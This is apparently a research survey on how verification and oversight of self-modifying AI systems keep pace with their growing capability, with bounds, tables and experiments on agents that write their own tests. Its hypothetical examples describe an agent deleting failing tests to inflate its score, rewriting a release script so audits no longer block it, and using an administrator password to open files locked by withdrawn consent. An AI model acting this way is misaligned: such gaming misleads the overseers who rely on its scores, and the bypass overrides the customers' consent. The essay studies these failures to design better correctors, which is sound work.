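# Whether correction keeps pace with capability in self-modifying AI systems

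## Self-improving systems and the processes that correct them

A self-improving AI system helps make its own next version. It may rewrite its code, retrain its weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training), edit its memory, or build a separate successor. I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite serves its current goal. Such proofs remain impractical for real software, so researchers use tests instead. The system makes a change, tests the result, and keeps it if the score is good enough. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, collected 1,250 papers on self-improvement from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them published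 in 2026.

A self-improving system that tests its changes, rather than proving that they help, has no guarantee that each change is an improvement. A trial can let a bad change through, and the changed system then helps to make the next change. These systems therefore depend on a corrector, which is any process, inside or outside the system, that detects bad changes and rejects, reverses or repairs them. A corrector can be a test suite, a human reviewer, or the system itself when it notices its own mistake. Whether a corrector keeps working as the system becomes more capable depends a good deal on where it sits and on what the system may rewrite.

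### One round of the loop

A coding agent (a language model with tools to read, write and run code) might have the job of copying customer records from incoming files into a database every night. The program it uses for this is in `policy.py`, along with the routines it uses to revise its own code. `tests.py` runs the program on sample files and counts the correct results. The agent is allowed to edit both. This job is hypothetical, but the pair of files comes from *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), in which language models edited a `policy.py` and a `tests.py` together over ten rounds, with Atari games as the task.

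They write the state of the system at round t as a pair, xₜ = (πₜ, Tₜ). Here π is the policy, meaning whatever determines the system's behaviour, and T is the set of tests. More generally T stands for a verifier, which is any test, model or scoring program that judges whether an output or a change is good. Write V(π, T) for the score that policy π gets on tests T. One round then goes like this:

1. The agent reads the current pair, the test results and the earlier feedback, and proposes a candidate pair (π′ₜ, T′ₜ).
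2. The verifier scores the candidate.
3. A gate turns the score into a decision to accept or reject.
4. If the gate accepts, the candidate becomes xₜ₊₁. If it rejects, xₜ₊₁ is the old pair again. Whichever version survives proposes the next change.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a diagnosis stage, in which the system identifies what is limiting it before proposing a change. Diagnosis also matters for correction, because a system that misjudges its weakness can spend many rounds making sound changes to the wrong thing.

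In practice, these loops often involve people more than this outline suggests. *Veritas* (2026), a project that builds verifiers for agent tasks, ran 32 rounds of edits. Each edit had to pass a mechanical check and then an acceptance rule, or the old version stayed. A model proposed the edit in 12 rounds, and the researchers designed the edits in the other 20. The acceptance rule also differed between the project's three phases.

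Now suppose that the record-copying program passes 16 of its 20 tests, a score of 0.80, and that the four failures all involve files that write the day before the month. If the agent cannot touch the tests, it has to change the program to raise the score. If it can, there is a cheaper way, which is to delete the four tests. The unchanged program then passes 16 out of 16. Repair and deletion both end at 1.00, and a little algebra separates them:

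V(π′, T′) − V(π, T) = [V(π′, T′) − V(π, T′)] + [V(π, T′) − V(π, T)]

The left bracket is the gain from the new program, measured on the new tests. The right bracket is the old program's gain from the change in tests alone. The brackets are 0.20 and 0 for the repair, and 0 and 0.20 for the deletion. A gate that compares only the two reported scores measures the sum of the brackets, which is 0.20 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the repair from the deletion.

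One could compute the brackets separately, though this requires another test run. That helps but is not enough, because deleting a test is sometimes right. If no customer ever writes the day first, those four tests were mistaken, and somebody has to know that. Even without cheating, an agent that simply optimises its own test score can end up with easier tests, as Guo and colleagues point out. They therefore measure separately how the policy performs under the real conditions of use, and call the difference between this performance and the self-reported score the verifier-deployment gap.

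### What the system changes

Systems modify themselves at several levels, and the shallowest is the output. CoSPlay, one of the systems that Chen and colleagues survey, generates candidate programs and candidate tests for a single problem and uses each to debug the other. Changes at this level mostly disappear when the task ends. Even at this level, self-written tests can miss errors, because a faulty program and the tests written alongside it tend to share the same mistake.

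Changes to memory and tools last longer. Live-SWE-Agent, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers, rewrites its own tools while it works on software problems. Some systems at this level have no gate to check changes. For example, A-MEM lets each new memory note revise older ones, and *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) lists it under "no validation".

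The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) starts with one coding agent that edits its own source code. The system archives the resulting variants and picks the parents of later variants from that archive. The selection process is not part of the code the agents can edit. R-Zero updates a model's weights instead. One copy of the model learns to pose problems at the edge of what another copy can solve, and both copies train as they go, without any human-written tasks.

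The deepest level of self-modification is changing the improvement procedure. Pu and colleagues explain the difference with three versions of a coding agent. The first adds an instruction to run tests before submitting work, which changes how it does its tasks. The second changes the rule by which it selects training examples, which changes how it learns. The third changes the procedure that revises such rules. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system of the third kind by putting the agent that does the tasks and the agent that modifies it into one editable program. The system developed features such as a persistent memory and a record of its own performance. Modifying agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics still produced better task agents when the researchers moved them to grading mathematical solutions, and nearly all of the benefit came from the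 modifying part. The underlying language model stayed frozen, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design proposal without experiments, ranks these levels by risk, from low for a single answer to very high for the improvement procedure, with weights above skills. Chen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that weights are riskier than skills. A deeper change is not necessarily harder to undo, since a laboratory can roll back a bad set of weights, whereas a corrupted skill in a library that many agents share will spread.

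Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, divides the subject differently, into the rules a system acts by, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criteria for deciding which changes to keep. In the example, the code that copies records is a rule, the routines that revise code are a mechanism, and the tests are a criterion. Koch places the Darwin Gödel Machine among systems that change their structure under criteria set from outside, and finds no uncontroversial current case of an artificial system that revises its own criterion.

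Much of the disagreement over whether an agent can change its own criterion probably comes from different views of what counts as the criterion. An agent that edits `tests.py` seems to change it, and Chen and colleagues describe a system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, that evolves agents and their evaluators together. But when the agent rewrites its tests, the rule "accept whatever passes the tests" stays the same. Koch argues that every definite judgement needs something that stays fixed while the judgement is made. If the old criterion is used to approve the new one, the old one in a sense still governs. If some other criterion is used, one has to specify it and explain how it relates to the old one. Koch calls this the evaluative lock. In practice, an agent cannot validate new tests by checking them only against themselves.

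### Where the corrector sits

A corrector can sit outside the system. In a sealed audit, an auditor runs each new version of the program on files that the agent has never had access to, and returns only "accept" or "reject". Guo and colleagues built one as a scoring program that rejects a new version if it scores below the current one by more than a set margin. A rejection restores both the program file and the test file, so a bad program's tests are not kept.

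It can also sit inside the system but stay fixed. `tests.py` might be read-only, so that the agent can run it and learn from it without changing it. The main experiments of Zhang and colleagues had this arrangement: the agents could rewrite their improvement procedure, while the way of evaluating them and of choosing which ones would have offspring did not change. Or the corrector can be inside and editable, like `tests.py` in the original example. (Where "inside" begins depends on where one draws the boundary, as Koch insists. If the system is the whole company, the auditor is inside it too.)

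Fixed, read-only tests kept where the agent runs have two weaknesses. First, an agent that can read twenty tests can fit its program to those cases, and Chen and colleagues expect systems to eventually game any fixed benchmark. Second, "read-only" is a setting that could be changed. Chen and colleagues report an argument that whatever can influence an agent can also reach any control running in the same place, and that a reliable guard therefore has to run elsewhere.

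There are still good reasons to let the agent edit its tests. Tests for last year's file formats do not help with this year's, and people cannot rewrite the whole specification after every edit. The Red Queen Gödel Machine starts from the problem that a verifier good enough for today's agent may be useless for its descendants. The central problem for most designs in the field is that the access that allows a corrector to grow along with the system also allows the system to weaken it.

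No position gives a perfect gate. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, when evaluation is unbounded, no gate that always finishes its computation can both refuse every non-improvement and catch every available improvement. The proof uses a candidate whose behaviour depends on the gate's decision about it, so that either verdict can be wrong. This is a worst case. When evaluation is bounded and the list of proposals is finite, the gate can check everything and meet both requirements, but only as measured by the score. If the score comes from 16 easy tests, even a complete check can accept a change that improves results only on those tests.

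### Four links between corrector and system

A corrector is coupled to a system when it gets informative evidence, has enough skill to interpret it, acts strongly and often enough, and gives verdicts that still take effect after the system has changed. Any of these four links can fail while the others hold.

An error can go uncorrected because the evidence doesn't reveal it. If every sample file writes the month first, a program that mangles day-first dates gets the same score as one that handles them, however carefully the auditor reads the score. The auditor may also lack the skill to notice an error that is on the screen, such as a record that reads "04/03" where the customer wrote "03/04". Auditors' skill is more likely to fall short as systems get better. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that human feedback may stop being informative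 enough for further improvement once models reach human level in a domain. They are writing about training, but a reviewer who can no longer tell which of two programs is better has the same problem.

Strength is how far a verdict changes the system, and frequency is how often verdicts come compared with how often the system changes. An auditor's verdict has little strength if the auditor can comment on a release but cannot block it. If an auditor checks one version every Friday while the agent releases ten each working day, up to fifty later versions can be built on a mistake before anyone finds it. It is not known how much outside checking is enough, and Chen and colleagues list this among the field's open problems.

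A correction process does not survive self-modification if, for instance, the agent rewrites its release script so that it no longer waits for the auditor's answer. The auditor still finds faults, but they no longer hold up a release. Pu and colleagues warn of this risk in systems that can modify their own auditing and rollback procedures. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) add in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that one unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it, while a change to the procedure that admits skills affects many later updates.

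Decoupling is the failure of one or more of these links while capability keeps growing. Strength in one link does not make up for a break in another, so even an excellent auditor is no use once the script no longer waits for the audit. The definition includes growth because a broken corrector on a system that no longer changes leaves old faults in place but does not let new ones build up. If the system keeps changing, the result is drift, a cumulative change in behaviour or aims away from what people intended. Pu and colleagues find that studies of reusable improvement procedures examine gains in capability more directly than they examine whether constraints held and interventions worked along the way. Evidence on the four links therefore comes mostly from separate experiments on separate systems.

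### Errors of skill and errors of aim

The garbled dates are an error of skill, a mistake that makes the system worse at what it is already trying to do. The agent is trying to copy records correctly, so if it discovers the fault, it has good reason to fix it.

Suppose some of the incoming files are locked because those customers have withdrawn their consent. The agent finds that an administrator password opens them, and it copies them too. More records reach the database, so a test that counts records gives a higher score. This is an error of aim, a mistake in what the system is trying to do, and the agent may not recognize it as a mistake. Gong and colleagues give a similar example, in which a coding agent finds a way around a permission, stores the workaround as a reusable skill because it scored well, and passes it on to a model that trains on the agent's work.

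Growing capability plausibly helps with the date bugs, since a better programmer writes fewer of them. It is much less clear that it helps with the locked files, since a better programmer may only be better at opening them. Chen and colleagues call a general form of this problem frame lock-in. A loop can be stable, honest and well supplied with outside evidence, and still pursue an objective that is no longer the right one. Other failures, such as a shrinking variety of outputs, show up in quantities that the loop already tracks, but to detect frame lock-in, someone has to judge the loop by criteria other than its own. Chen and colleagues concede that the evidence for frame lock-in is scattered.

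Whether an error is one of aim or of skill also depends on what one takes the aim to be. A-Evolve-Training, an automated system that ran several rounds of training on a language model, found that its development score had diverged from its results on an external target, and began to treat suspicious gains in that score as evidence against a candidate. This looks like the correction of an aim if the score is taken as the aim, but relative to the external target, which people had chosen, the system was correcting an error of skill that it had the evidence to catch.

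The record-copying agent has no such target. If it adds a test that requires the locked files to reach the database, any later version that respects the locks will fail that test, and the gate will reject the repair.

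## What a corrector can learn from tests the system writes for itself

If a program and its tests share a wrong assumption, such as that all customers write the month first in dates, the tests pass just as they would if the assumption were true. Guo and colleagues put a bound on how well a corrector can do from such results alone, then ran experiments on how agents perform when they rely on their own tests.

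### A bound on self-generated evidence

Suppose that a gate must accept or reject a proposed change using only what the agent can see: the code, the tests and their results, and the record of earlier rounds. Write α for the probability that the gate rejects a harmless change, and β for the probability that it accepts a harmful one. Let P₊ be the distribution of the visible evidence when the change is harmless, and P₋ the distribution when it is harmful. Then

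α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

TV stands for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if harmless and harmful changes produce the same evidence, and 1 if the evidence always distinguishes them.

The gate rejects a harmless change with probability α and a harmful one with probability 1 − β. Because rejection is an event, these two probabilities can differ by at most the total variation distance, so (1 − β) − α ≤ TV. Rearranging gives the bound.

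With a distance of 0.2, the two error rates sum to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. Suppose the gate's only evidence is whether all the tests pass, which they do after 90% of harmless changes and 70% of harmful ones. If it accepts the changes that pass and rejects the rest, it rejects 10% of the harmless changes and accepts 70% of the harmful ones, for a sum of 0.8. No other rule based on this evidence gets a lower sum.

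How much damage this does depends on what share of the proposals are good, which the bound doesn't take into account. If half of 100 proposals are harmful, this gate accepts 45 harmless changes and 35 harmful ones. But good proposals may be much rarer. *Veritas*, which kept an edit only if it improved agreement with official labels on held-out tasks, kept 4 of 32 edits, or one in eight. Some of the other 28 may have been useless rather than harmful. But if only one in eight proposals were harmless, the same gate would accept about 11 harmless changes and 61 harmful ones per 100 proposals.

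If the agent thinks harder about its test results, it can bring a poorly designed gate closer to the bound but not below it, because the bound covers every possible rule for using the same evidence. More tests help only if they provide new information. For example, a thousand more sample files with the month first would not help the record-copying agent.

The bound does not specify how large the distance is in any real system. Guo and colleagues point out that it also doesn't show that self-generated evidence is always uninformative, or that their own remedy is the smallest or the only one. The same inequality applies to an outside auditor, with the auditor's evidence in place of the agent's, so an outside signal helps only if it separates good changes from bad ones in ways that matter in use.

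For some jobs the distance is probably large. If the task is to sort a list, the code and the definition of sorting are enough to determine whether a change is right, so a gate that judges it wrongly lacks skill rather than evidence. The record-copying agent is in a worse position because reading `policy.py` cannot show how next month's customers will write their dates. Even in open-ended writing, a verifier that evolves alongside the system can provide some information. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports that a separate critic model preferred about 70% of the revisions that such a verifier had accepted, compared with about 52% of those it had rejected.

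### Ten rounds of Atari games

Guo and colleagues chose a task in which the agent has to discover what works by trial and error. Seven language models each worked on five Atari games for ten rounds, starting from a weak program and an initial set of tests. The researchers scored the final program on five hidden random seeds, with six complete episodes for each. They also altered the game's dynamics in ways the model could not observe, such as "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous move instead of carrying out the new one.

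Without any protection, all 35 programs, one for each of seven models in each of five games, ended with a score of at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, yet 15 of them did worse than random play. GPT-5.5 ended with full marks on its own tests in all five games, including Seaquest, where its program scored zero and random play averages 68.

The count of 15 somewhat overstates the result. Six of the 15 programs are in Pong, where the worst possible score is −21 and random play averages −20.7, so they are only just below random. Four more come from a single model, Qwen3.6-Plus, which fell below random in every game. Still, the six Pong programs lost every point, which makes them useless, and they had self-scores between 0.83 and 1.00.

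Better programs often didn't have higher pass rates on their own tests. A pass rate is not a forecast of a game score, so a program can legitimately pass 90% of its tests and still play badly, but the rate should at least be higher for better programs. On Ms. Pac-Man, Gemini-3-Flash ended with 1,572 points and a self-score of 0.81, while Qwen3.6-Plus ended with 180 points and a self-score of 0.93, so anyone choosing between them by self-score would have picked the worse one.

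Low final scores have two causes. Sometimes the agent never finds a good program, and its tests are too easy to reveal this. Sometimes it finds one and then overwrites it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, rose to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the pass rate stayed near 100%. A gate can stop an agent from overwriting a good program, but it can do little to help the agent find one.

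Guo and colleagues therefore compared six ways of deciding which changes to keep. Their fullest comparison used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. With no protection, every valid change is kept. Under "stricter tests only", the agent may strengthen its tests but not weaken them. Under "beat a baseline", the program also has to outperform a trivial one on a check that the agent writes. Under "own tests with rollback", the results of the agent's tests determine whether a change is kept, and a rejection restores the previous program and tests. Under the sealed audit, called SEAL, the outside scoring program's results determine whether a change is kept. The last condition is the same audit, but with its numerical scores revealed after a rejection.

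| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Beat a baseline | Own tests with rollback | Sealed audit | Audit with leaked scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
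| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

These are the final Breakout scores under hidden conditions, averaged over three runs. The figure after ± is half the gap between the best and worst runs. Random play scores 1.7, and the human reference is 30.5. The sealed audit more than doubled the average final score across the six models, from 9.1 to 21.5.

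Restrictions on the tests did not help much. Both "stricter tests only" and "beat a baseline" did worse than no protection for four of the six models. An agent can make its tests stricter about situations that rarely come up in use, and it can beat a trivial program while losing most of what the current program does well. This is roughly what the bound implies, since neither restriction supplies information about the hidden conditions.

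Leaking the audit's scores lowered the average from 21.5 to 15.4. Guo and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the agent learning more about how to pass the audit from a score than from a bare "reject", so that the audit can become another target to optimize. But Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro alone accounts for about three fifths of the drop, and in all five rows where the sealed version did better, its lead is smaller than half the range of its three runs. The experiment gives no sign that leaking scores helps, and only weak evidence of how much it hurts.

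### Outside evidence or keeping the old version?

The sealed audit brings in outside evidence, but it also restores the old version whenever it rejects a change. Restoring the old version could help even if the evidence were poor, because an agent that keeps rewriting a good program will probably damage it eventually. Anything that slows the rewriting may therefore preserve more of what the agent has found.

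The condition that combines the agent's own tests with rollback is meant to separate these effects. It does badly in the table, averaging 9.6 over the five models that finished in time, compared with 9.8 for no protection and 21.6 for the sealed audit. By these figures, nearly all of the benefit comes from the outside evidence. However, the conditions did not all get the same number of candidate programs, so some of the benefit could come from more search.

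Guo and colleagues then ran a pilot on four of the models with equal numbers of candidates. The average was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with the agent's own tests and rollback, and 15.4 with the sealed audit. Self-written tests with rollback therefore achieved about 80% of the sealed audit's gain (6.2 of 7.7 points). In the earlier comparison, the same four models averaged 7.5, 10.1 and 18.3, so self-written tests with rollback achieved only about 24% of the gain.

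It isn't clear why these two estimates are so far apart. GPT-5.5 with its own tests and rollback scored 7.2 in the first comparison and 19.9 in the second, a larger difference than most of the effects under study. The pilot controls for search, so it is the better guide to the question, but its table gives no ranges, and both figures would need many more runs to be reliable.

The pilot also measured how far each program had fallen from its best score by the end of the run. The average fall was 6.9 points without protection, 0.5 with self-written tests and rollback, and 0.4 with the sealed audit. The agent's own tests were therefore almost as good as outside evidence at preserving what the agent had already found. Most of the remaining 1.5-point gap between the two conditions comes from higher peaks under the sealed audit. A gate can lower the peak by wrongly rejecting a good program, but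 with so few runs, luck in the search could also produce a difference of this size.

None of the six conditions included a gate that rejected changes at random, as often as the sealed audit does. This would have been a useful comparison because it would have allowed rollback without using any evidence. If the random gate had also raised the average to 13 or 14, that would have meant the agent's tests added almost nothing, whereas an average near 8 would have meant they were fairly informative.

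It seems safe to say that letting every change through is a bad policy, and that much of the harm in the pilot came from having no way to undo changes. Outside evidence accounted for between about a fifth and three quarters of the total gain for these four models. Guo and colleagues conclude that some outside signal is necessary once the agent writes its own verifier, but the pilot does not support a claim that strong. Self-written tests may well be enough to detect that a program has become much worse, and still miss conditions that nobody told the agent about.

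Guo and colleagues also conclude that weaker agents tend to damage their earlier work while stronger ones are more stable. The pilot gives little support for this. Without protection, GPT-5.5 lost 9.5 points from a peak of 17.0, which is more than half, and Gemini-3-Flash lost about half. MiniMax-M2.7 lost a somewhat larger share, but from a peak of only 3.6. These results give no sign that an agent able to find a strong program can also be relied on to keep it.

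### When the outside auditor is wrong

An outside audit is still a sample, so it can rank two programs in the wrong order. In one longer run, the sealed audit accepted a second program because it scored 14.2 on the audit, against 12.7 for the first. Under the hidden conditions of use, the second program did worse, scoring 13.8 against the first one's 17.6. The audit then rejected all 19 later candidates, which protected the agent from further losses but also kept the worse program in place.

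The audit's tolerance for losses is itself a weakness. Some tolerance is sensible because scores are noisy, and the audit sets it at the larger of a fixed minimum and a set fraction of the current score. But the audit compares each candidate with the current version, not the best one so far, so small losses can add up. If the tolerance were 5%, ten successive losses of just under 5% would all pass, and the program would end with about 60% of its original score. Comparing candidates with the best version so far would prevent this, but it would also reject more candidates that scored low only by chance.

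On three other games, with four models each, the audit raised the final score in 9 of 12 comparisons, left it unchanged in 2 and lowered it in 1. Both ties were in Pong, where the agents scored −21 with and without the audit and never found anything worth protecting. The largest gain was on Ms. Pac-Man, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 204 to 1,092.

These successes also depend on the audit measuring the right thing. This is relatively easy to arrange in an experiment, because the researchers decide the conditions of use. The auditor of the record-copying agent, however, has to guess what next year's files will look like. If the auditor is wrong about them in the same way as the agent, sealing the audit off will not help.

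An automated auditor may fail to check something that its instructions tell it to check. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform that collects records of an agent's work to train a model on. A language model acts as a gate by scoring how diverse the collection is, and a collection that scores too low is not supposed to be used for training. The researchers tested 172 settings, with ten runs each, varying the judge model, the prompt, the imbalance of the data and other factors. In the setting that the platform actually used, the gate did not account for imbalance at all, though its instructions covered it. The same gate worked in other settings, and no error message showed where it was failing. A few test cases with known answers, each needing only a handful of model calls, would have exposed the fault.

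### When capacity outgrows the evidence

A fixed set of tests can also become inadequate as the system grows. Suppose the record-copying agent can add special cases to its program, such as "if the file has this name, write this record". A program with room for twenty special cases can pass any twenty tests, so passing them is no evidence that it will copy a twenty-first file correctly.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call the general problem the utility-learning tension. A change may improve a system's results now while undermining the conditions it needs to learn reliably from data. They measure capacity by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which for a set of yes-or-no predictors is the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. A set containing one fixed predictor has VC dimension zero. If the agent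 can add up to twenty special cases, the dimension is at least twenty.

Their main theorem concerns the set of all predictors that an agent could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes. It shows that a learner with enough examples is guaranteed to come very probably close to the best predictor in the set, whatever the source of data, if and only if the VC dimension of the whole set is finite. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because every version of a program has VC dimension zero, but an agent that can move to any program can fit any data.

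The theorem matters mainly if agents have a reason to let their capacity grow. Wang and colleagues prove that capacity grows without limit under two assumptions. The agent can always make a change that raises the VC dimension by at least one without worsening the fit to the data at hand, and it places some value on capacity itself. The agent then counts each such change as an improvement and accepts it, so after t changes the dimension has grown by at least t.

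The conclusion depends heavily on the second assumption, since an agent that values capacity for its own sake will accumulate it. Wang and colleagues answer that the theorem about guarantees does not need this assumption. Any rule that permits increases in capacity can take the agent past the limit, even if the agent only cares about its test results. They mention coding agents that add code templates, a planner or a verifier. Each addition may be sensible, but together they enlarge the range of programs the agent can reach faster than the evidence can support.

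The proposed remedy is a rule with two gates. The capacity gate requires every accepted version to stay inside a set of predictors, fixed in advance, with VC dimension at most K. The validation gate requires the error rate on separate validation data to fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which the measured error of any predictor in the set is likely to differ from its true error, and τ is a safety margin. The new version's true error may be ε higher than measured, and the old version's ε lower. Subtracting both from the required drop leaves τ, so with high probability every accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ. If the true error starts at 0.20 and τ is 0.02, the system can accept at most ten changes.

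A standard bound shows how the evidence needed grows with capacity. Up to a constant factor,

ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Solving for n gives (K + ln(1/δ)) / ε². The following figures set the constant to 1 and δ to 0.05, so they show the growth and are not a guide to real requirements.

| Capacity K | Examples needed for ε = 0.05 | ε with 5,200 examples | Fall in error needed to pass (2ε, with τ = 0) |
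|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,200 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 41,200 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 401,200 | 0.44 | 0.88 |

Once K is large, ten times the capacity requires about ten times the evidence. If the evidence stays at 5,200 examples, the gate becomes harder to pass as capacity grows. At a capacity of about 1,300, it would require error to fall by more than 1, which is impossible. With only the record-copying agent's 20 tests, even a capacity of 10 gives an ε of 0.81, and no change could pass.

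The two gates put the burden of proof on the change, whereas the sealed audit of Guo and colleagues accepts a change unless it is clearly worse. The gates' rule prevents small losses from adding up, but it also rejects small but real improvements. Neither rule works with tests that the agent writes to suit itself. The two gates' guarantee assumes that the validation examples are drawn independently from the same source as the cases the system will meet in use, and that the agent cannot loosen the gates.

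Worst-case bounds of this kind are also very pessimistic for modern machine learning. Large neural networks often do well on new data although their capacity far exceeds what such bounds would allow, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that a system that can keep enlarging itself loses the guarantee, and that good behaviour by large fixed models does not replace it. That seems right, but it means we cannot use the theorem to predict when a real system will start to go wrong. Such a prediction would require a usable measure of the capacity of, say, a coding agent with tools and memory, which they describe as an open problem.

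Their numerical experiments are small and leave the capacity gate largely untested. The agent could change the degree of the polynomial it fitted to data. Over five seeds, the final test loss was 0.409 without the two gates and 0.350 with them. But the cap on capacity was 31 and the highest degree was 30. A polynomial of degree 30 in one variable has 31 coefficients, so the cap may never have blocked anything, and the improvement may come entirely from the validation gate.

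The same reasoning applies to human feedback, which is also a finite sample. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), Wang, Dorchen and Jin argue that a system whose capacity outgrows its supply of corrections can satisfy each correction as a special case without changing its general behaviour. For example, if a customer complains about a garbled date, the agent might fix dates for that customer only. In a small synthetic study, they trained one classifier up to a fixed limit on the total size of its update steps and let another continue to 2.4 times that limit. The two had similar accuracy, at 0.917 and 0.915. After both received the same corrective training, accuracy on held-out correction data rose by 0.0050 for the first classifier and 0.0044 for the second. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is much smaller than the reported spread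 of about 0.004 in each figure. The study also held the model's capacity fixed, so its results are more relevant to overlong training than to growth in capacity.

Sealed evidence requires far fewer test cases than these bounds suggest, because the number depends on how much the agent can learn about the audit, not on the agent's capacity. To measure one program's error rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 740 independent cases, if the program was finished before the agent learned anything about them. If the auditor reuses the same cases for ten rounds and answers only "accept" or "reject", the answers can lead the agent to at most 1,024 different programs, including the original. About 2,100 cases are enough to measure all of them to the same accuracy, and each further round adds about 140 cases. If the auditor also reveals the score to two decimal places, each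 further round can add more than 900.

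## Whether the ability to check grows with the ability to do

Those case counts apply only if the auditor can tell a right result from a wrong one. Anyone can compare a copied date with the original file, but judging a long proof or a research paper takes some of the same skill as writing it. If a self-modifying system moves on to harder work and its corrector does not get better at judging it, the second link fails, however good the evidence is.

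The usual reason for optimism is that checking is often easier than doing. Solving a sudoku takes search, but checking a finished grid only requires reading its rows, columns and boxes. Researchers can measure how much language models benefit from this difference.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed the measure. Let f be a model that generates answers, and J(f) its average score on a task, such as the share of answers that are correct. A verifier g, which may be the same model, scores each answer. A rule w turns the scores into weights, for example by keeping the answers above a threshold and dropping the rest. The generation-verification gap is the improvement from this filtering:

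gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f)

f[w(g)] stands for the model's answers after filtering. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. When it checks its own work, it accepts 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. It keeps 54 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, which raises its accuracy from 60% to 54/70, or 77%, so the gap is 17 percentage points. If it accepted 90% of both correct and wrong answers, the gap would be zero.

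A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room for improvement. They calculate it for each question and then average the results. In the example, the relative gap is 17/40, or about 0.43.

The relative gap can rise even if the model gets no better at telling right from wrong. Write p for the model's accuracy, a for the share of correct answers it accepts and b for the share of wrong ones. A little algebra gives

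relative gap = 1 − b / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If accuracy rises to 90% while a and b stay at 90% and 40%, the model keeps 81 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. The gap shrinks to 5 points, but the relative gap grows to 0.53.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, on school and competition mathematics. The smallest models solved some of the problems but had no gap, or a negative one, under nearly every method of checking. When models reasoned in writing before giving a score, the relative gap rose roughly in line with the logarithm of pretraining compute (the amount of calculation used in initial training). The absolute gap showed no such trend.

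Part of that rise probably follows from the algebra alone, since larger models are also more accurate. But a stronger model's remaining mistakes are presumably subtler, so it takes a better checker to keep b at 40%. When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator, holding the other model fixed. In mathematics, then, checking seems to have roughly kept up with doing, though the results don't show that it improved faster.

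The gap disappears on trivia. The largest Qwen-2 model (72 billion parameters) answered 41% of 3,610 factual questions correctly, and filtering changed the accuracy of every model in the family by less than a percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact in training or did not, so checking adds little. A system that stores facts in its own memory would therefore get almost no protection against errors from rereading them.

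Most models also gained nothing from checking on sudoku, where solutions are supposed to be easy to check. On 288 small puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 2% and did not benefit from checking. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9%, and 26% of the solutions it kept after checking were correct. A task can be easy to check in principle and still be too hard for a given model to check. Song and colleagues guess that the models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training, but few checked sudokus.

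The gap also shrinks when a model trains repeatedly on its own filtered answers. In Qwen-1.5 models, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for models of 7 and 72 billion parameters. The larger model started from a higher level but did not improve for more rounds by judging its own answers.

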